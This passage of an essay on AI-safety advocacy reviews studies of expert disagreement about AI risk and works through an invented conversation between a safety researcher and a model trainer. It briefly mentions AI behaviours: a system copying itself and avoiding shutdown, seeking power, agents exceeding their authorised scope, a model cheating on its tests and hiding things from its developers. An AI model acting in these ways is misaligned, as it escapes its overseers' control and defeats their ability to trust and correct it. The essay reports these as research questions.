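Allies can be a problem too. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore told Shapira that Yudkowsky's public behaviour made it harder for her to do AI safety work publicly. Some effective altruists had the same worry about outsiders. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the more technocratic ones hesitated to talk to Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Many people on the left distrusted the safety community because they saw it as part of the same Silicon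 Valley tribe as the companies. Sun was surprised that a coalition formed anyway.

An advocate can partly protect herself by speaking only for herself, because if she never claimed to represent effective altruism, she doesn't have to answer for everything its members do. Some jobs make it difficult to speak only for oneself. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left her communications post at the UK's AI Security Institute and, as Shapira puts it, went independent "to speak her mind unfiltered". An advocate who stays in such a job can tell the engineer there are things she can't discuss.

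She should also mention any ties that bear on her advice, such as a salary from an effective altruist funder. If the engineer first learns about one of these ties from a hostile article, he will reasonably wonder what else she left out.

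## What research on disagreement shows about such conversations

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and gave them eight weeks to find out why. Researchers call this kind of joint study by opponents an adversarial collaboration. It was a careful test of whether long, well-informed discussion changes minds about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

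*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study of two groups of eleven people. The sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events in many fields. The concerned group were all specialists recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

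The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, afterwards | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
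| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance within 1,000 years that AI causes extinction or some other severe harm | 30% | 40% |

The gap shrank by about five points, only partly because of persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had turned their attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

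Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair, one person from each group, from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by only about 5%.

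The two groups mostly had different cruxes. Sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems that had sought power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. Neither group would have learned much from the near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about. An advocate can therefore spend an hour on evidence that would change her own mind but not the engineer's. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which is a reason for engineers to hear about AI risk from other engineers.

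Most of the remaining disagreement came from long-term expectations. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group looked to the precedent of large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and placed more trust than the sceptics did in arguments with several theoretical steps.

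The last row of the table is more encouraging. The groups nearly agreed when the question covered a thousand years and included harms short of extinction. One sceptic thought policymakers should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This is a clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement, since eight weeks of discussion had barely changed the groups' probability estimates.

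The study has some limits here. It was small, most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than engineers, and its main question was about risk rather than slowing down. It also took place three years before the attack on Hugging Face. The sceptics had said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. The attack didn't settle the METR question, but it was such a demonstration, so a new study might well find that views shift more.

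### Interviews with AI researchers

One-to-one conversations with AI researchers have had more encouraging results. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to at least one of two leading conferences. Gates presented standard arguments for AI risk and asked what they thought. At some point in the interview, 55 called the basic alignment argument valid. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work.

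A single conversation rarely does so well, but the study had no comparison group, and people are not very good at judging what changed their minds. Researchers who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, so such an effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry. None of the thirteen people who had said they might be interested in alignment research later reported doing anything new. Advocates should probably wait a few months before judging whether an engineer's enthusiasm in a meeting has led to anything.

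How Gates recruited people is also relevant to the argument about candour. In the invitation, Gates asked about the greatest benefits and risks of AI but didn't mention AI safety. This was an omission rather than a lie, and the interviewer then presented the arguments openly. Few people accepted, and Gates thought those who did were friendlier than average. Since 95% of the people Gates later wrote to replied, few can have felt badly tricked.

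A survey sent to more people found more agreement than online quarrels suggest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote to about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An engineer who calls the risks exaggerated may still think technical researchers should be concerned about them.

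Field found that most people saw AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research.

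This seems too hopeful. People who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, and the superforecasters stayed sceptical after 80 hours of the kind of exposure that Field recommends. Short texts did not change opinions by a statistically significant amount either, whether respondents read one of three warnings about powerful technologies or an ordinary news article.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 machine learning researchers. They liked technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, especially a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, and disliked philosophical ones, including essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that effective altruists admire. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential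 risk, so the researchers may have liked them because they contained little to object to. The survey measured how much people liked and agreed with each text and how informative they found it, but not whether it changed their minds. Similarly, a conversation that opens with shared concerns may be pleasant only because nobody has mentioned the disputed part.

Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, three researchers affiliated with the AI institute Mila, publicly criticised the open letters of 2023 and explained their objections to a member of the safety community that September. They were happy for people to study extinction risk but didn't want governments to make it a global priority. Richards would have supported the extinction statement if it had called the risk something "researchers need to consider".

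The three critics also complained about shifting definitions. Sridhar had seen people start with an AI that pursues its own goals, then switch to humans misusing a powerful AI. When Lajoie said he thought extinction unlikely, people would list other harms, as if he had denied those too. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates disagreements over definitions from those over facts, causes and morals. Agreeing on definitions first would have spared Lajoie some frustration. The critics were also willing to campaign with the safety community for audits, interpretable AI systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

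### A blunt talk at Harvard

Newcomers seem much easier to persuade than experts. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a discussion of about 35 minutes, which was followed by audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

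| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These figures support Soares's view that bluntness doesn't have to put an audience off, but they provide very little evidence about engineers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered the second survey right after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. There was no control group, and the speaker helped write the paper. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people.

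Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares think the rise in confidence among people who changed their estimates is a sign of greater clarity, but an hour spent mostly with one persuasive speaker can make people confident whether or not he is right.

### Evidence from other subjects

None of these studies compared advocates who state their aim with advocates who don't. Research on other subjects comes closer to making this comparison, but its participants were mostly voters, mock jurors and members of the public.

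*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that, in experiments, hearing about disagreement among experts tended to have bad effects, such as making people trust the science less, whereas a margin of error around a number generally did no harm. An advocate who reveals that the safety community is split over a pause may therefore lose some credibility with a listener who had assumed it was united. But few AI engineers assume that, because the community argues in public.

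In *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors held a damaging fact against a side less when its own lawyer revealed it first than when the opposing lawyer did. This fits the claim that an engineer will trust an advocate less if he discovers her aim than if she tells him. But the jurors learned the damaging fact in both cases, whereas an engineer won't always discover an aim that an advocate keeps to herself.

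The idea that a strong demand makes moderate ones look reasonable gets less support. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments in which people read about groups campaigning for animal rights or against climate change. People supported a moderate group more when its movement also contained a radical one, but the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical aims. An advocate who politely asks for a worldwide halt has a radical aim and moderate tactics, so these experiments give no reason to expect that her request will make safety testing more popular. The result is also a poor reason to destroy property, since extreme tactics tend to make people dislike the group that uses them.

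Deep canvassing is more useful as a model for the conversation itself. Canvassers ask voters about their own experiences, listen without judging, and tell stories of their own. Kalla and Broockman (2020) tested the method in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*. In one experiment, arguments alone did not change attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, but the same conversation with an exchange of stories had a small effect that lasted at least four months. The canvassers didn't have to hide which policy they supported. However, prejudice is very different from a technical forecast, and an engineer who thinks alignment is going well will want evidence as well as a sympathetic listener.

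### Behind closed doors

Safety advocates and people from AI companies also meet privately. The Curve, a conference on the future of AI, took place in October 2026 under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Zvi Mowshowitz attended and could not report as many details as he wanted.

The rule probably makes it easier for an employee to admit that a pause appeals to her, or for an advocate to admit that a treaty might fail. Participants can learn that their opponents are more reasonable, or more numerous, than they had thought. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone changed their mind, and they can't assume the participants are typical, because people who accept such an invitation already want to talk. An employee's frank remark also does little for colleagues who weren't there, because they don't know it came from someone at their company.

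Organisers could learn more without breaking the rule. They could poll guests anonymously before and after, as Kestin and Soares did, and again three months later. They could also help people with opposed views publish a joint text, as the rival forecasters did in Asterisk after their workshop.

### One conversation, held twice

Suppose Ruth, a safety researcher, wants an international halt to training stronger models. She meets Tomas, who trains models at a frontier company and thinks a halt would be a mistake. Both people and their numbers are invented.

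In the first version Ruth opens with what they share and doesn't mention the halt. She asks what worries him about the latest agents. He says they sometimes go beyond their authorised scope, and his team usually finds out late. Within an hour they have sketched a blind trial to test how well his team finds flaws that outsiders have planted. Tomas offers to show the plan to his manager. On the way out he asks how she would feel if his team found every flaw. "Much better about your next model," she says. Her answer is true, but he leaves thinking the trial would satisfy her.

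Ruth has gained a good plan and a willing partner in an hour. But a month later, a colleague shows Tomas her name on a petition for a treaty. He has to explain to his manager why he promoted a test designed by someone who wants to end their project, and he may wonder if she designed it so that his team would fail. Ruth has also learned nothing about why he opposes a halt. If he had asked her directly whether she wanted his company to stop training, she could have kept her secret only by refusing to answer or by lying.

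In the second version, Ruth starts by saying that she wants all the leading countries to halt together, under inspection. She adds that she isn't asking Tomas's company to stop alone, and that she would like to work with him whatever he thinks of the idea. Tomas, irritated, says sick people can't wait and tells her about a brother whose disease has no treatment. Ruth asks about the brother before she argues, then describes the week her own team failed to notice a model cheating on its tests.

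Ruth asks Tomas whether he would accept a halt if every country verifiably joined. He says he would perhaps accept one for a year, but not for ten, because researchers will learn to align strong models by working with them. Ruth doubts that companies would notice if a strong model were hiding something. Whether they would is a factual question that matters to both of them, and it leads to the same blind trial. This time they write down their predictions first. Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that Tomas's team will miss most of the flaws, and Tomas puts it at 20%. They also write down how the result would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

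| | Ruth | Tomas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| If his team misses most of the flaws | 36% | 6% | 30 points |
| If his team finds most of them | 16% | 1% | 15 points |

If the chance of failure is 45%, halfway between their predictions, the trial narrows the gap between their estimates from 28 points to about 22 on average. The gap shrinks only because they expect different results. If both had put the chance at 45%, neither could have expected the trial to raise or lower their own estimate on average, and the average gap would have stayed at 28 points. So they should look for tests whose results they would bet on differently, which may not be the tests they both find most interesting.

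If his team does badly, the gap grows a little, but Tomas's estimate triples, and he says he would then want his company to hold back its next model. They put that in their joint proposal, along with a requirement that the outsiders publish the results. They add a note that Ruth would still want a halt after a good result and that Tomas would still oppose an international one after a bad result.

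The second version could easily have gone worse. Tomas might have ended the meeting after Ruth's first sentence, and there would be no trial. Even if he stays, they spend much of the hour disagreeing, and his manager may reject the plan because of Ruth's views. But Tomas knows whom he is working with, and the trial tests something that could change his position.

Ruth could combine the two approaches by starting with his worries about agents and bringing up the halt ten minutes or so later. She should tell him before he agrees to take the plan to his manager, because her aim affects that decision, and sooner if he asks. She can still spend most of the hour on the trial, since being open about the halt doesn't oblige her to keep arguing for it.

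The experiments on mock juries and canvassing make this combination look sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI engineers in a controlled experiment. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to one of the three openings, make sure everyone eventually learns the advocate's aim, and ask three months later who is still willing to cooperate. They would need about 390 engineers for each opening to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. If one in ten accepted, as in Field's survey, they would have to send nearly 12,000 invitations without revealing what the study was about.
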